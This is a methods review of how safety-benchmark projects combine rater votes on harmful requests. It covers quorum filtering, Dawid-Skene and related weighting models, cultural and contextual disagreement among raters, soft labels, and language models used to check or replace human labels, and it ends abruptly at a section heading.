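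In *Hatemoji* (2021), a test of hate expressed through emoji, three annotators judged 3,930 cases. The researchers reviewed the 289 cases on which the annotators disagreed or that any of them flagged as unrealistic, replaced 119, and had the annotators label the replacements. Agreement on the final set was 0.85 on Randolph's kappa, which for two labels is the same as PABAK. The original votes would give at least 0.90 even if all 289 cases had been disagreements, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated 0.85 and whether the replacements raised agreement.

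Filtering can also make an automatic judge look more accurate, as with the WildGuard classifier on responses to XSTest. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses. It matched all 39 responses on which the three human annotators agreed, so a unanimity filter would have raised its accuracy from 90% to 100% without changing the judges. Foo and Khoo preferred unanimity to a majority of their three models partly because it scored higher against their own labels, but they calculated that score only on texts where the models agreed. Some of the advantage may have come from leaving out the difficult texts.

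The same ambiguity affects *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which tested fact-checking systems on social media posts with user-written annotations. When the researchers kept only posts with annotations that more than 70% of users had rated helpful, the systems' scores began to rise and the number of posts fell sharply. They concluded that broad agreement gives cleaner labels, but it could equally select easier posts, which would also raise the scores. Telling these explanations apart would require rechecking a sample of labels at each threshold.

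Projects can avoid most of these problems by keeping undecided items in the calculation. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people check each label in a sample. The majority matched the dataset's label on 82.7% of the sampled responses, and the researchers counted 5–5 ties as mismatches instead of dropping them. A project can also recalculate its main result with the undecided items excluded, counted as safe and counted as unsafe. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, the success rate of attacks on the model fell by about 36 percentage points under all three rules, but the choice of rule couldn't have mattered much because only 12 of the 175 items were undecided. A tougher check would have included the 52 items settled by a 2–1 vote.

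*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended HateCheck to other languages, removed no cases, even though its annotators disagreed with the intended labels more often than HateCheck's had. The researchers published the annotators' labels and marked the cases where the majority differed from the intended label. Readers can apply a stricter quorum to those votes and count the cases it removes.

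## Weighting raters and settling disputed items

A quorum counts every vote equally, which wastes information when some raters are more careful than others. Suppose six raters judge a pool in which half the requests are harmful. Two careful raters are right 95% of the time, the other four are right 60% of the time, and all six err independently. A "harmful" vote from a careful rater multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while the same vote from one of the other four multiplies them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. "Harmless" votes divide the odds by the same amounts.

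| Who votes "harmful" | Harmful–harmless | Five of six | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful raters, none of the others | 2–4 | undecided | 98.6% |
| One careful rater, all four others | 5–1 | harmful | 83.5% |
| Both careful raters, three of the others | 5–1 | harmful | 99.9% |
| Neither careful rater, all four others | 4–2 | undecided | 1.4% |

In the first row, the odds of harm are 19² / 1.5⁴, or about 71 to 1, but the quorum rule leaves the request undecided and a simple majority vote labels it harmless. In the second row, the careful raters' votes cancel out, so the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The label meets the quorum but would be wrong about one time in six.

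Over the whole pool, a five-of-six quorum would leave 56% of requests undecided and get 0.65% of its labels wrong. A project that accepted a label whenever the two careful raters agreed would leave under 10% undecided and get 0.28% wrong. A simple majority of all six, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 87% of the time, which is worse than either careful rater alone. But a project rarely knows in advance which raters are careful.

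### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with this problem in patient records, where several doctors may note different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater an error table. For harm labels, the table records how often the rater flags harmful requests and how often they flag harmless ones. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$, then

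$$P(\text{true label of item } i = k \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

The formula needs the error tables, and filling in the tables requires the true labels. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a rough probability of harm for each request, such as its share of "harmful" votes.
2. Fill in the error tables and $\pi$ by counting. A request with a 67% probability of harm counts as two thirds of a harmful request and one third of a harmless one.
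3. Use the formula to recalculate each request's probability of harm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

After one round on the five invented requests judged by raters A to F, the probability of harm rises from 67% to 83% for the joke about the boss and falls from 50% to 32% for the door lock. Rater A marked everything harmful, so A's votes no longer affect the result. D and F flagged four of the five requests, so their "harmful" votes on the door lock count for less than C's "harmless" vote.

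The error tables also help tell a cautious rater from a careless one. A rater who flags 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones is right only about 70% of the time when the pool is half harmful and half harmless. This rater's "harmful" votes are weak evidence of harm, but a "harmless" vote divides the odds of harm by 40.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model's result contradicts the majority vote. Adapted to harm labelling, the example assumes that 20% of requests are harmful, and that two raters label a request "harmful" while a third labels it "harmless". The first two raters wrongly flag 40% and 30% of harmless requests, so their votes are weak evidence, while the third misses only 10% of harmful requests. The model gives an 11% probability that the request is harmful.

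EM can settle on a solution that is not the best, although Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the result is hard to characterise in general. A common precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the solution that fits the votes best.

### What MACE and GLAD add

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes a simpler model for detecting spammers, called Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE). In this model, each rater either gives the true label or ignores the item and answers from a personal habit, such as always clicking the first option. With five possible answers, MACE estimates five numbers per rater and Dawid-Skene estimates twenty. For yes-or-no harm labels, both estimate two, so MACE loses this advantage. MACE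 also treats every label as equally likely beforehand, which suits a balanced benchmark better than ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) adds the difficulty of each item. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) sets the probability of a correct vote at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the rater's skill and $1/\beta$ is the item's difficulty. As an item gets harder, every rater's accuracy moves towards 50%. GLAD can therefore represent requests that leave raters guessing, but it cannot represent well a request like the one for "fullz", which leads most competent raters to the same wrong answer.

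In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper says good raters outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then have been almost perfect. An error rate of 11.2% makes sense only if the ratio was reversed, so the simulated crowd probably had very few good raters.

### Weighted models against majority voting

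On real data, weighting helps most when raters differ widely in quality. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four language datasets with trusted labels. The table also includes Whitehill and colleagues' test on photographs of smiles, which Mechanical Turk workers classified as genuine or merely social.

| Task | Items | Majority vote | Weighted model |
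|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 800 | 90% | 92% (Dawid-Skene), 93% (MACE) |
| Which event came first? | 462 | 94% | 94% (both) |
| Which sense does a word have? | 177 | 99% | 99% (both) |
| What does a phrase refer to? | 5,892 | 88% | 94% (Dawid-Skene), 93% (MACE) |
| Is a smile genuine? | 160 | 72% | 78% (GLAD) |

The votes on phrases came from an online game with a few excellent players and many poor ones, so there was a lot to gain from telling them apart. There was little to gain on word senses, where nearly everyone was already right. The gain on smiles amounts to only ten photographs.

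*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) argues that plain majority voting beats Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good raters, citing Paun and colleagues among others. But in Paun and colleagues' comparison, majority voting tied with Dawid-Skene on two datasets and did worse on the other two. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, found across six datasets that models estimating both rater ability and item difficulty were more stable than most alternatives but weren't always the best choice.

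Hovy and colleagues also compared MACE with a quorum. Leaving out the 10% of items on which MACE's confidence was lowest raised its accuracy from 93% to 95% on sentence implication and from 94% to 97% on the order of events. Requiring more matching votes out of ten raised accuracy less and left more items without a label.

None of these tests used harm labels. The closest application to safety is Meta's Theodon, a model for finding posts that break the company's content rules. According to *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, violations often make up less than 0.1% of posts, so a classifier first picks out likely ones for people to label. Theodon then combines the votes with the classifier's score to estimate both the labels and each labeller's performance. The paper describes a working system, but it doesn't show how much Theodon would improve on a majority vote for requests to a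 chatbot.

For harm datasets, weighting raters probably helps most with an unscreened crowd and less with raters who have passed a strict test, since the test removes much of the difference between them. Few projects have tried it, and Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported using a probabilistic model to combine votes.

### Where the estimates fail

A project needs at least three raters to estimate error rates from votes alone, as *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains. Two raters' yes-or-no votes give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater). Three raters give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applied Dawid-Skene to labels from just two language models, used 400 human labels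 to set the starting estimates.

Each rater also has to label enough items. In the example with five requests, rater E voted "harmful" only once, on the threat to the witness. After one round, E's rate of flagging harmless requests is zero in the error table, so a single "harmful" vote from E would outweigh everyone else. Passonneau and Carpenter prevent such extremes by adding a small fixed amount to every count.

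Real crowds can have similar problems. A rater who gets 16 of 20 known items right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%, and a rater at the top of that range should get more than seven times the voting weight of one at the bottom. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a rater who labels 20 will usually see no harmful ones, so nobody can tell how well that rater detects them. Some models handle sparse data by pulling each rater's estimates towards the group average. This worked well for Paun and colleagues on the Mechanical Turk data but less well on the data from the game, where the average matched neither the good players nor the poor ones.

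The more serious danger is that the model treats a shared error as the truth. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", because it scores raters by how well they agree with their peers. If only one of six raters knows what "fullz" means, the model counts her correct vote as a mistake and gives less weight to her votes on other requests.

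Weighting raters can produce worse labels than a majority vote. Suppose three of six raters copy their labels from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and the other three judge independently and are each right 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene fits these votes best by treating the chatbot's answers as the truth. It then estimates that the three who copy are 100% accurate and the independent raters are 74% accurate. Its labels are right 80% of the time, compared with 87% for a majority vote with ties broken by a coin toss.

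The best protection against a bias that raters share is to include requests with trusted labels. Paun and colleagues used about five per category to check that the model had not swapped the categories. Catching a shared bias would take more of these requests, chosen to include the slang, disguised requests and borderline cases that most raters are likely to get wrong.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that every item has one true label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that majority voting can override defensible minority interpretations. A weighted model can do the same. It also treats the minority raters as error-prone, so their labels count for less even on requests where nobody disputes the policy.

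### Strict and lenient raters

Two raters can rank requests in the same order and still disagree about where harm begins. A Rasch model places requests and raters on one scale. In the simplest version for yes-or-no votes, the log-odds that a rater says "harmful" are $\theta - \alpha$, where $\theta$ is how harmful the request is and $\alpha$ is the rater's threshold. If $\theta$ is 0, a strict rater with a threshold of −1 flags the request 73% of the time, and a lenient one with a threshold of 1 flags it 27% of the time. Six strict raters would reach a five-of-six quorum for "harmful" 49% of the time, and six lenient ones would reach it less than 1% of the time.

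A project can estimate each rater's threshold for calling a request harmful and use it to correct for who happened to be on each panel, without assuming that either the strict or the lenient raters are wrong. The panels must overlap enough to be compared. This produces a harm score, but the policy still needs a cutoff for refusal.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this approach to people and language models. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Their model for moving from one answer to the next more hateful one is

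$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to endorse the question, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's threshold and $\tau_k$ is the extra step to answer $k$. They call $\alpha$ "severity", which is confusing because raters with higher severity are less likely to flag a comment.

All nine language models in the main comparison flagged comments more readily than the median person. Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less.

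A single threshold per model did not capture all the differences, though. The models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech but less likely than expected to label it as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters identified a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the models. All nine models also had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, so subtracting one number per rater would not remove this bias.

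Agreement statistics would not have revealed some of these problems. On the violence question, the models reached an alpha of 0.758, but their use of the five answers didn't follow the intended order from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

### Settling disputed items

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between two raters is to ask for a third vote. Zhang and colleagues did this when workers sorted the replies in 6,000 Twitter dialogues into 18 categories, 17 of them malevolent. The third vote is independent if the worker doesn't know about the dispute, but with 18 categories, the third worker may choose one that neither of the first two chose.

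The first two workers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 overall and 0.74 on the malevolent part. When the researchers included the third votes and used a weighted Fleiss' kappa, the figures fell to 0.76 and 0.62. The drop may come partly from the change of coefficient and partly from the extra votes on disputed replies.

An expert can recognise a term like "fullz" when six ordinary raters can't. The expert should judge before seeing the votes, because knowing that the panel split 4–2 could influence the decision. Even then, replacing the votes with the expert's answer can waste information. If ordinary raters are right 80% of the time, a 4–2 vote gives odds of 16 to 1 that the majority is right. An expert who is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, so if the two disagree, the expert is only slightly more likely to be right. The expert deserves more weight on requests that need special knowledge,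 because ordinary raters are less accurate on them. A second expert should judge a sample of the disputed requests, so that their final labels don't depend on one person's unchecked opinion.

Raters who discuss an item can point out clues that others missed, but their votes are no longer independent. Four raters who agree afterwards may have found the right answer or given in to the most confident person. If raters have to talk until they agree, kappa will be 1 even if their original votes were random. Agreement therefore has to be calculated from the votes cast before the discussion.

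Kakkar and colleagues followed this order for HarmThoughts. Their raters first labelled 691 sentences independently. The raters and researchers then reviewed the disagreements together, refined the definitions and settled the final labels by majority vote. These decisions had a wide effect because a language model used the labelled sentences as examples when it labelled all 56,931 sentences in the dataset.

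However, the two groups' kappas (0.74 and 0.80) measure agreement under the definitions used before the review. They may also overstate agreement on new material. The researchers developed their categories from 691 sentences in 13 reasoning traces, and the raters also labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. If these were the same sentences, the raters were applying the categories to the examples used to develop them.

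Rewriting the policy can settle a class of disputes at once. For example, a rule that allows questions about opening one's own lock would help with every similar request. Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches, measuring quality after each one and revising the instructions before the next. After a revision, the project has to relabel earlier requests that the new rule affects, or the dataset will contain labels from two policies. To test the new wording, the project needs independent votes on new requests, preferably from raters who took no part in the discussion.

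## When disagreement reflects values, culture or missing context

A clearer policy or an expert can settle a disputed request if some raters have made a mistake. But raters can also split because the request lacks context, or because they understand it and disagree about what is acceptable. The vote count doesn't show which reason applies. Each request below could easily divide six raters.

| Request | Why raters might split | What would probably settle it |
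|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long email thread, then (in the last line) write a reply that tricks the customer into giving a card number | Carelessness: some raters stop before the last line | Reading the whole request |
| Pick a standard door lock | Unclear policy: the rules forbid help with burglary but don't mention locks | A rule about lock picking |
| Set up an Instagram page that imitates a celebrity's | Missing context: it could be for a marketing class or a scam | Knowing the user's purpose |
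| Write a cruel joke about my boss's weight | Differing values: some people think such jokes do no real harm | Possibly nothing |

### Telling the causes apart

Asking raters to judge some requests again a few days later is a good test for carelessness. It can distinguish the two invented pools with a kappa of 0.55. Raters in the first pool make scattered mistakes, while those in the second are evenly divided on 45% of requests. In both pools, two raters disagree on about 23% of requests. If raters' mistakes in the first pool are independent each time, they will also contradict their own earlier answers on about 23% of requests. Raters in the second pool will hardly ever contradict themselves, because their opinions are stable.

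Showing raters the same request twice can't distinguish an opinion from a stable misunderstanding. A rater who wrongly believes that the policy forbids all questions about locks will give the same wrong answer both times. Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

Raters' written reasons can reveal misunderstandings, as well as disagreement that the votes hide. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate 1,000 prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler and invited them to comment. For an image of a secretary sitting on a table, raters gave "sexual" as the reason for harm 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. A yes-or-no label would count all of these as agreement. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", several raters pointed out that people would mistake the paint for blood if they saw the image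 without the prompt.

The comments were optional. A third of the raters left none, while 14% left more than 20 each, so optional comments come mostly from the raters who comment often. A project that wants to know why its raters disagree should require all of them to give reasons on a sample of requests.

Changing the question can also reveal why raters disagree. Wang and colleagues asked each rater how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it, and the second rating was consistently higher. The question "Is this harmful?" doesn't specify whose reaction matters, so two raters with the same opinion can vote differently.

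*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, closes this gap by telling raters to judge responses from the perspective of the population at risk, not of the person making the request. When a second parent judged 120 pairs of responses that the parent panel had already compared, the preferences still differed on 29.2% of them. There was no comparison group without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped. A project can measure the effect of clearer wording by giving it to a random half of its raters. If items that split 3–3 under the old wording get 6–0 votes in that half, the old wording caused the split.

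### How a stated purpose changes the vote

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test for missing context. It paired each request, taken from SORRY-Bench, with one context meant to make it safe to answer and another meant to make it unsafe. The contexts include details such as who is asking and why. Their format comes from *contextual integrity*, a privacy theory in which the same flow of information can be acceptable or not depending on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists 450 requests, each with two contexts, and about 21 raters for each of the resulting 900 items.

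Context had a large effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001), which is strong evidence that raters who see a request without context are partly guessing at its purpose. The result doesn't show how often real requests lack a decisive detail, because the researchers intended the two contexts to shift judgments in opposite directions.

Sun and colleagues chose their number of raters with a *power analysis*, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Panels of three are too small. Even if the vote on a request changed from 3–0 in one context to 0–3 in the other, a split that extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. With about 20 raters per context, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% "harmful" to 90%. Detecting a change from 50% to 70% would take more than 90 raters per context. A panel of 21 is therefore large enough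 to detect large shifts on individual requests, but not modest ones.

Missing context can also make harmful answers look safe. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) tested advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances scored the advice 5 out of 7 ("safe"), while those who did scored the same advice 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

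### One hundred ratings of each request

For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues asked raters to apply their own values instead of giving them a policy. They started with 5,692 requests and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to plainly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 requests, and 64% of those selected were at the three middle levels of harm.

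One hundred people in the US, recruited on Prolific, rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100. The researchers fixed the ends of the scale with a question about the weather in Seattle (0) and one about trafficking children across borders (100), and told raters to use their own judgment for everything else.

Carelessness probably explains little of the raters' disagreement. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed an attention check. The remaining raters gave average scores of 92 to three obviously harmful extra requests and 7 to three obviously harmless ones.

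Raters disagreed most about requests at middle to high levels of harm (0.4 to 0.8 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 1). One such request was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Ratings that average close to either end of the scale have little room to vary, which explains some of this pattern, but not why disagreement was greater on the harmful side of the middle than on the harmless side.

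The researchers then tested how well the content of a request and the traits of a rater predict the ratings.

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Features of the request and rater traits | 30.7% |

Raters gave higher ratings to requests that involved immediate dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime, than to requests about psychological or social harm. Raters who used social media more or had more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation didn't predict ratings on their own.

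The 2.3% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15, even though the traits included demographics and answers to long questionnaires on morals, values and empathy. The figure is low partly because the study used requests that ranged from harmless to appalling, so differences between requests accounted for much more of the variation than differences between raters could. Still, a project that recruits a balanced mix of ages and political views can't assume it has captured the range of opinion about harm.

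A rater's previous ratings were far more informative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. With a written summary of the person's apparent values, the error was 23.3 points, so the summary lost much of the information in the individual ratings.

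This improvement is good evidence that people disagree in consistent ways, because random mistakes on 100 requests can't help predict ratings of the next 50. It is weaker evidence that they have different values, because some people may avoid the top of the scale, and a model can learn that habit without learning anything about their morals. Checking whether the model also predicts how each person ranks the requests would help separate differences in values from differences in how people use the scale.

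The WildGuard classifier gives one answer for everybody. Its yes-or-no labels were off by 40.3 points, slightly worse than random guesses (38.6), and its probabilities were off by 36.4. The comparison puts yes-or-no labels at a disadvantage because they can only count as 0 or 100, and many of the requests were chosen for falling in between.

### What DICES shows about groups of raters

Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to compare the judgments of demographic groups. Raters read a conversation of up to five turns in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot, and judged the chatbot's last reply. In the smaller set of 350 conversations, they answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe.

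The researchers aimed for equal numbers of US raters in 12 groups, made by combining three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. All 123 raters judged every conversation, so differences between groups couldn't come from one group having seen worse conversations. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining votes were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". The larger set, with raters in the US and India, is less suitable for comparing groups because each rater saw only some of its conversations.

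Which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a reliability coefficient, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer and multiracial raters had the smallest. These results describe agreement within each group, not between groups. Two groups could each be unanimous and give opposite labels. Aroyo and colleagues also concluded that some demographic traits influence safety judgments more than others.

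In-house safety experts had labelled all 350 conversations, and the crowd's majority vote differed from their label on 34%. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

With 104 votes per conversation, random variation in sampling can't explain such a one-sided gap between the experts and the crowd. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know or understand. Alternatively, the crowd may have understood the rules but been more tolerant. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet cleanly separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

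### Six raters from Nigeria and India

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 short English dialogues from DIASAFETY, a dataset with labels from Western raters. The volunteers also had to give a reason for each label. All six agreed with one another and with the original label on only 32.6% of the dialogues.

Unanimity among seven raters is a strict standard, so that figure is less striking than it looks. If seven people from the same town each independently chose the right label 85% of the time, they would all agree on 32% of dialogues.

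The direction of the change is more informative. The new raters labelled far more dialogues unsafe in every category.

| Problem with the chatbot's reply | Unsafe, original labels | Unsafe, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Biased opinion | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 55% | 96% |
| Ignoring a risk | 49% | 89% |
| Giving advice reserved for professionals | 36% | 81% |
| Agreeing with something toxic | 49% | 80% |
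| All dialogues | 46% | 88% |

The aggregation rule produced some of this increase. Ajayi and colleagues labelled a dialogue unsafe if at least three of the six raters did, so a 3–3 tie counted as unsafe and a "safe" label needed four votes.

In their written reasons, raters often said they marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had not objected to a user's prejudiced or abusive remark, even if the reply itself was polite. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures value confronting bad behaviour more than tactfully ignoring it. That may be true, but the policy is also unclear. It classifies agreement with a toxic remark as unsafe without specifying whether silence counts as agreement, and the raters treated it as though it did. Clarifying this could change many of these labels even if the raters' values stayed the same.

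The comparison also mixes differences in culture with differences in method. In two of the five categories, the original labels came from classifiers, and people had checked only 200 samples. One of these categories, professional advice, had the most disagreement between the old and new labels (56%). Isolating the effect of culture would require Western raters to repeat the task with the same training and the same requirement to give reasons.

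Three people can't represent Nigeria or India, and two thirds of the volunteers lived outside their country of birth. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 among the Indian raters, 0.19 among the Nigerian raters and 0.32 among all six. The three Nigerians agreed with one another less than the whole group did, although kappa also depends on how often each group said "unsafe". Ajayi and colleagues cite CREHate, a broader study of hate speech in which raters from five English-speaking countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts.

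### What a single label leaves out

Suppose a user asks for jokes about an ethnic group that makes up 10% of the rater pool. In that group, 90% would call the request harmful, compared with 30% of the other raters. Overall, 36% of raters would call it harmful, so a large panel would label it harmless by majority vote.

A panel of six randomly chosen raters would include nobody from the group 53% of the time. Under a two-sided five-of-six quorum, the project would leave the request undecided and delete it 67% of the time, label it harmless 30% of the time, and label it harmful less than 3% of the time. Nobody using the dataset would know that almost everyone in the group objected to the request.

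The main argument against publishing only a majority or quorum label is that the minority may be the people whom the harm would affect, and they may notice an insult or a threat that others miss. Screening tests can make this worse by removing, before the vote, raters who disagree with the researchers. Even when no particular group is involved, two comments can get the same "toxic" label although raters were far more divided about one of them, as The Decoder explains in a report on Google research.

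The simplest remedy is to release every vote, as the BriansIDP repository for *CASE-Bench* does. Adding anonymous information about the raters' backgrounds lets researchers compare groups, although a detailed profile could identify someone.

*Soft labels* keep the split in the training data. Instead of labelling a 4–2 vote "harmful", the project records it as 0.67. If $q$ is the share of "harmful" votes and $p$ is the probability of harm that a classifier predicts, the usual training loss is

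$$-\,q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The classifier therefore learns to express doubt about requests like those that divided the raters. Training on the six votes as six separate examples has the same effect.

Soft labels based on only a few votes are very imprecise. A 4–2 vote gives a soft label of 0.67, but if every level of support was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the share of potential raters who would call the request harmful is between 29% and 90%. Soft labels also represent all disagreement as doubt, whatever its cause. If three of six raters miss the last line of the email request, its soft label is 0.5, although the request is plainly an attempt at fraud.

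With *group-wise reporting*, a project publishes the result for each group of raters next to the overall label. In the ethnic jokes example, readers would see 90% and 30% instead of 36%.

A *jury model* predicts how each individual rater would vote on a new request. The developer chooses the jury's members, and the model combines their predicted votes. If half the seats go to the group that the jokes are about, the expected share of "harmful" votes rises from 36% to 60%, enough to reverse the majority label of a large jury, even though no rater's opinion has changed. The method makes the developer choose openly whose judgment should count, but it doesn't provide a way to determine the right choice.

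Jury models also need a lot of data about each rater. GPT-4.1 was still off by about 20 points after seeing 100 of a person's ratings, and many crowdworkers label only a few dozen items. A rater's age, education and politics would be a poor substitute, because rater traits explained so little in PluriHarms.

### The case for a single label

A chatbot that receives the request for a joke about the boss has to respond in some way. With a soft label of 0.67, the developer still has to choose a cutoff above which the model refuses.

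The right cutoff also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, because the share of raters who object to a request measures only their opinion of it. If one rater in six recognises "fullz" as stolen personal data, the model should refuse a request to buy some, even though the soft label is only 0.17. If five in six find a joke tasteless, refusing to write it may still be wrong. A developer who uses a single cutoff cannot refuse the first request and allow the second.

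Besides refusing or fully complying, a model can give partial help or ask what the user wants the information for. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when users explain their purpose, using 398 requests that look harmful and the innocent purposes CASE-Bench supplies for them. The 14 models tested initially provided 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the innocent purpose called for. In conversations where the simulated user clarified that purpose, the range rose to 37.0% to 75.2%.

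Clarification helps with missing context, but the average harm score rose for all 14 models, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that increase comes from the scoring, since Zheng and colleagues used the worst reply in each conversation, and longer conversations have more chances to produce a bad one. Scores also rose without any clarification, though by less. The simulated users were always innocent, whereas a real user could lie about their purpose.

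The strongest argument for a single label is that a published policy can settle many of these disputes, since raters then only have to apply it. CASE-Bench takes this approach for one category, labelling every request about child-related crimes unsafe regardless of context or votes.

A written policy still reflects somebody's values, but people who object to a rule can read it and argue with the company that wrote it. That is harder with a label from six anonymous raters. This advantage disappears when the policy leaves the decision to raters' common sense.

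Defenders of a single label can also point out that results for small groups are very noisy. After the removals, the smaller DICES set had 13 multiracial raters and 25 White ones. If half of all multiracial people would call a reply unsafe, a sample of 13 would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. For 25 raters, it would be about 20. More conversations don't fix this, because the same 13 people judge all of them and may be unusual in the same way each time. If a researcher compares two groups on 350 conversations, about 17 differences could pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

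This is a good reason not to change a label based on 13 people's votes on one conversation, but a weaker reason to withhold the votes, since other researchers could combine them with new ratings from the same groups. A project can publish one label for the chatbot to follow and still release the votes. If the vote on the joke about the boss stays at 4–2 after the raters have read it twice, seen a clear rule and learned the user's purpose, the project can use its policy to decide what the chatbot does and still record in the dataset that two people disagreed.

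## Language models as raters and as panels

Labelling projects increasingly use language models to apply a written policy to thousands of requests. The models check labels that people have given, label items in place of people, or vote as a panel whose majority becomes the label.

### Checking human labels

Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the human majority labels in WildGuardTest and reread the items where the two differed. If the majority label is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items and GPT-4 independently makes mistakes on 10%, GPT-4 will disagree with 45 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 950 right ones. Rereading those 140 items would find 45 of the 50 mistakes. If GPT-4 instead shares 30 of the raters' 50 mistakes, rereading the disagreements can find only 20.

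The researchers reread only the items on which GPT-4 and the raters disagreed, so labels could change only towards GPT-4's answer. That probably gave GPT-4 a small advantage when they later compared it with guard models on the same test. Rereading a random sample of the items on which GPT-4 and the raters agreed would have shown how many mistakes they shared.

*AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well models judge conversations with AI companions. One trained annotator sorted 2,123 conversations into nine categories, and the combined verdict of six open models matched those labels with a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers. Some revisions surely fixed mistakes, but in others the annotator may have deferred to the models, and the final labels favour any model that resembles the six. It would be safer for the annotator to judge the disputed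 conversations again without seeing the models' answers, with undisputed conversations mixed in.

A model can also help explain a rater's habits. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag the DICES conversations with features such as "asks for advice" or "changes the subject". They then found simple rules that approximated each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine. A vote count can't show this. In tests on raters that were language models, the rules reproduced 71–83% of the labels.

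### Replacing raters

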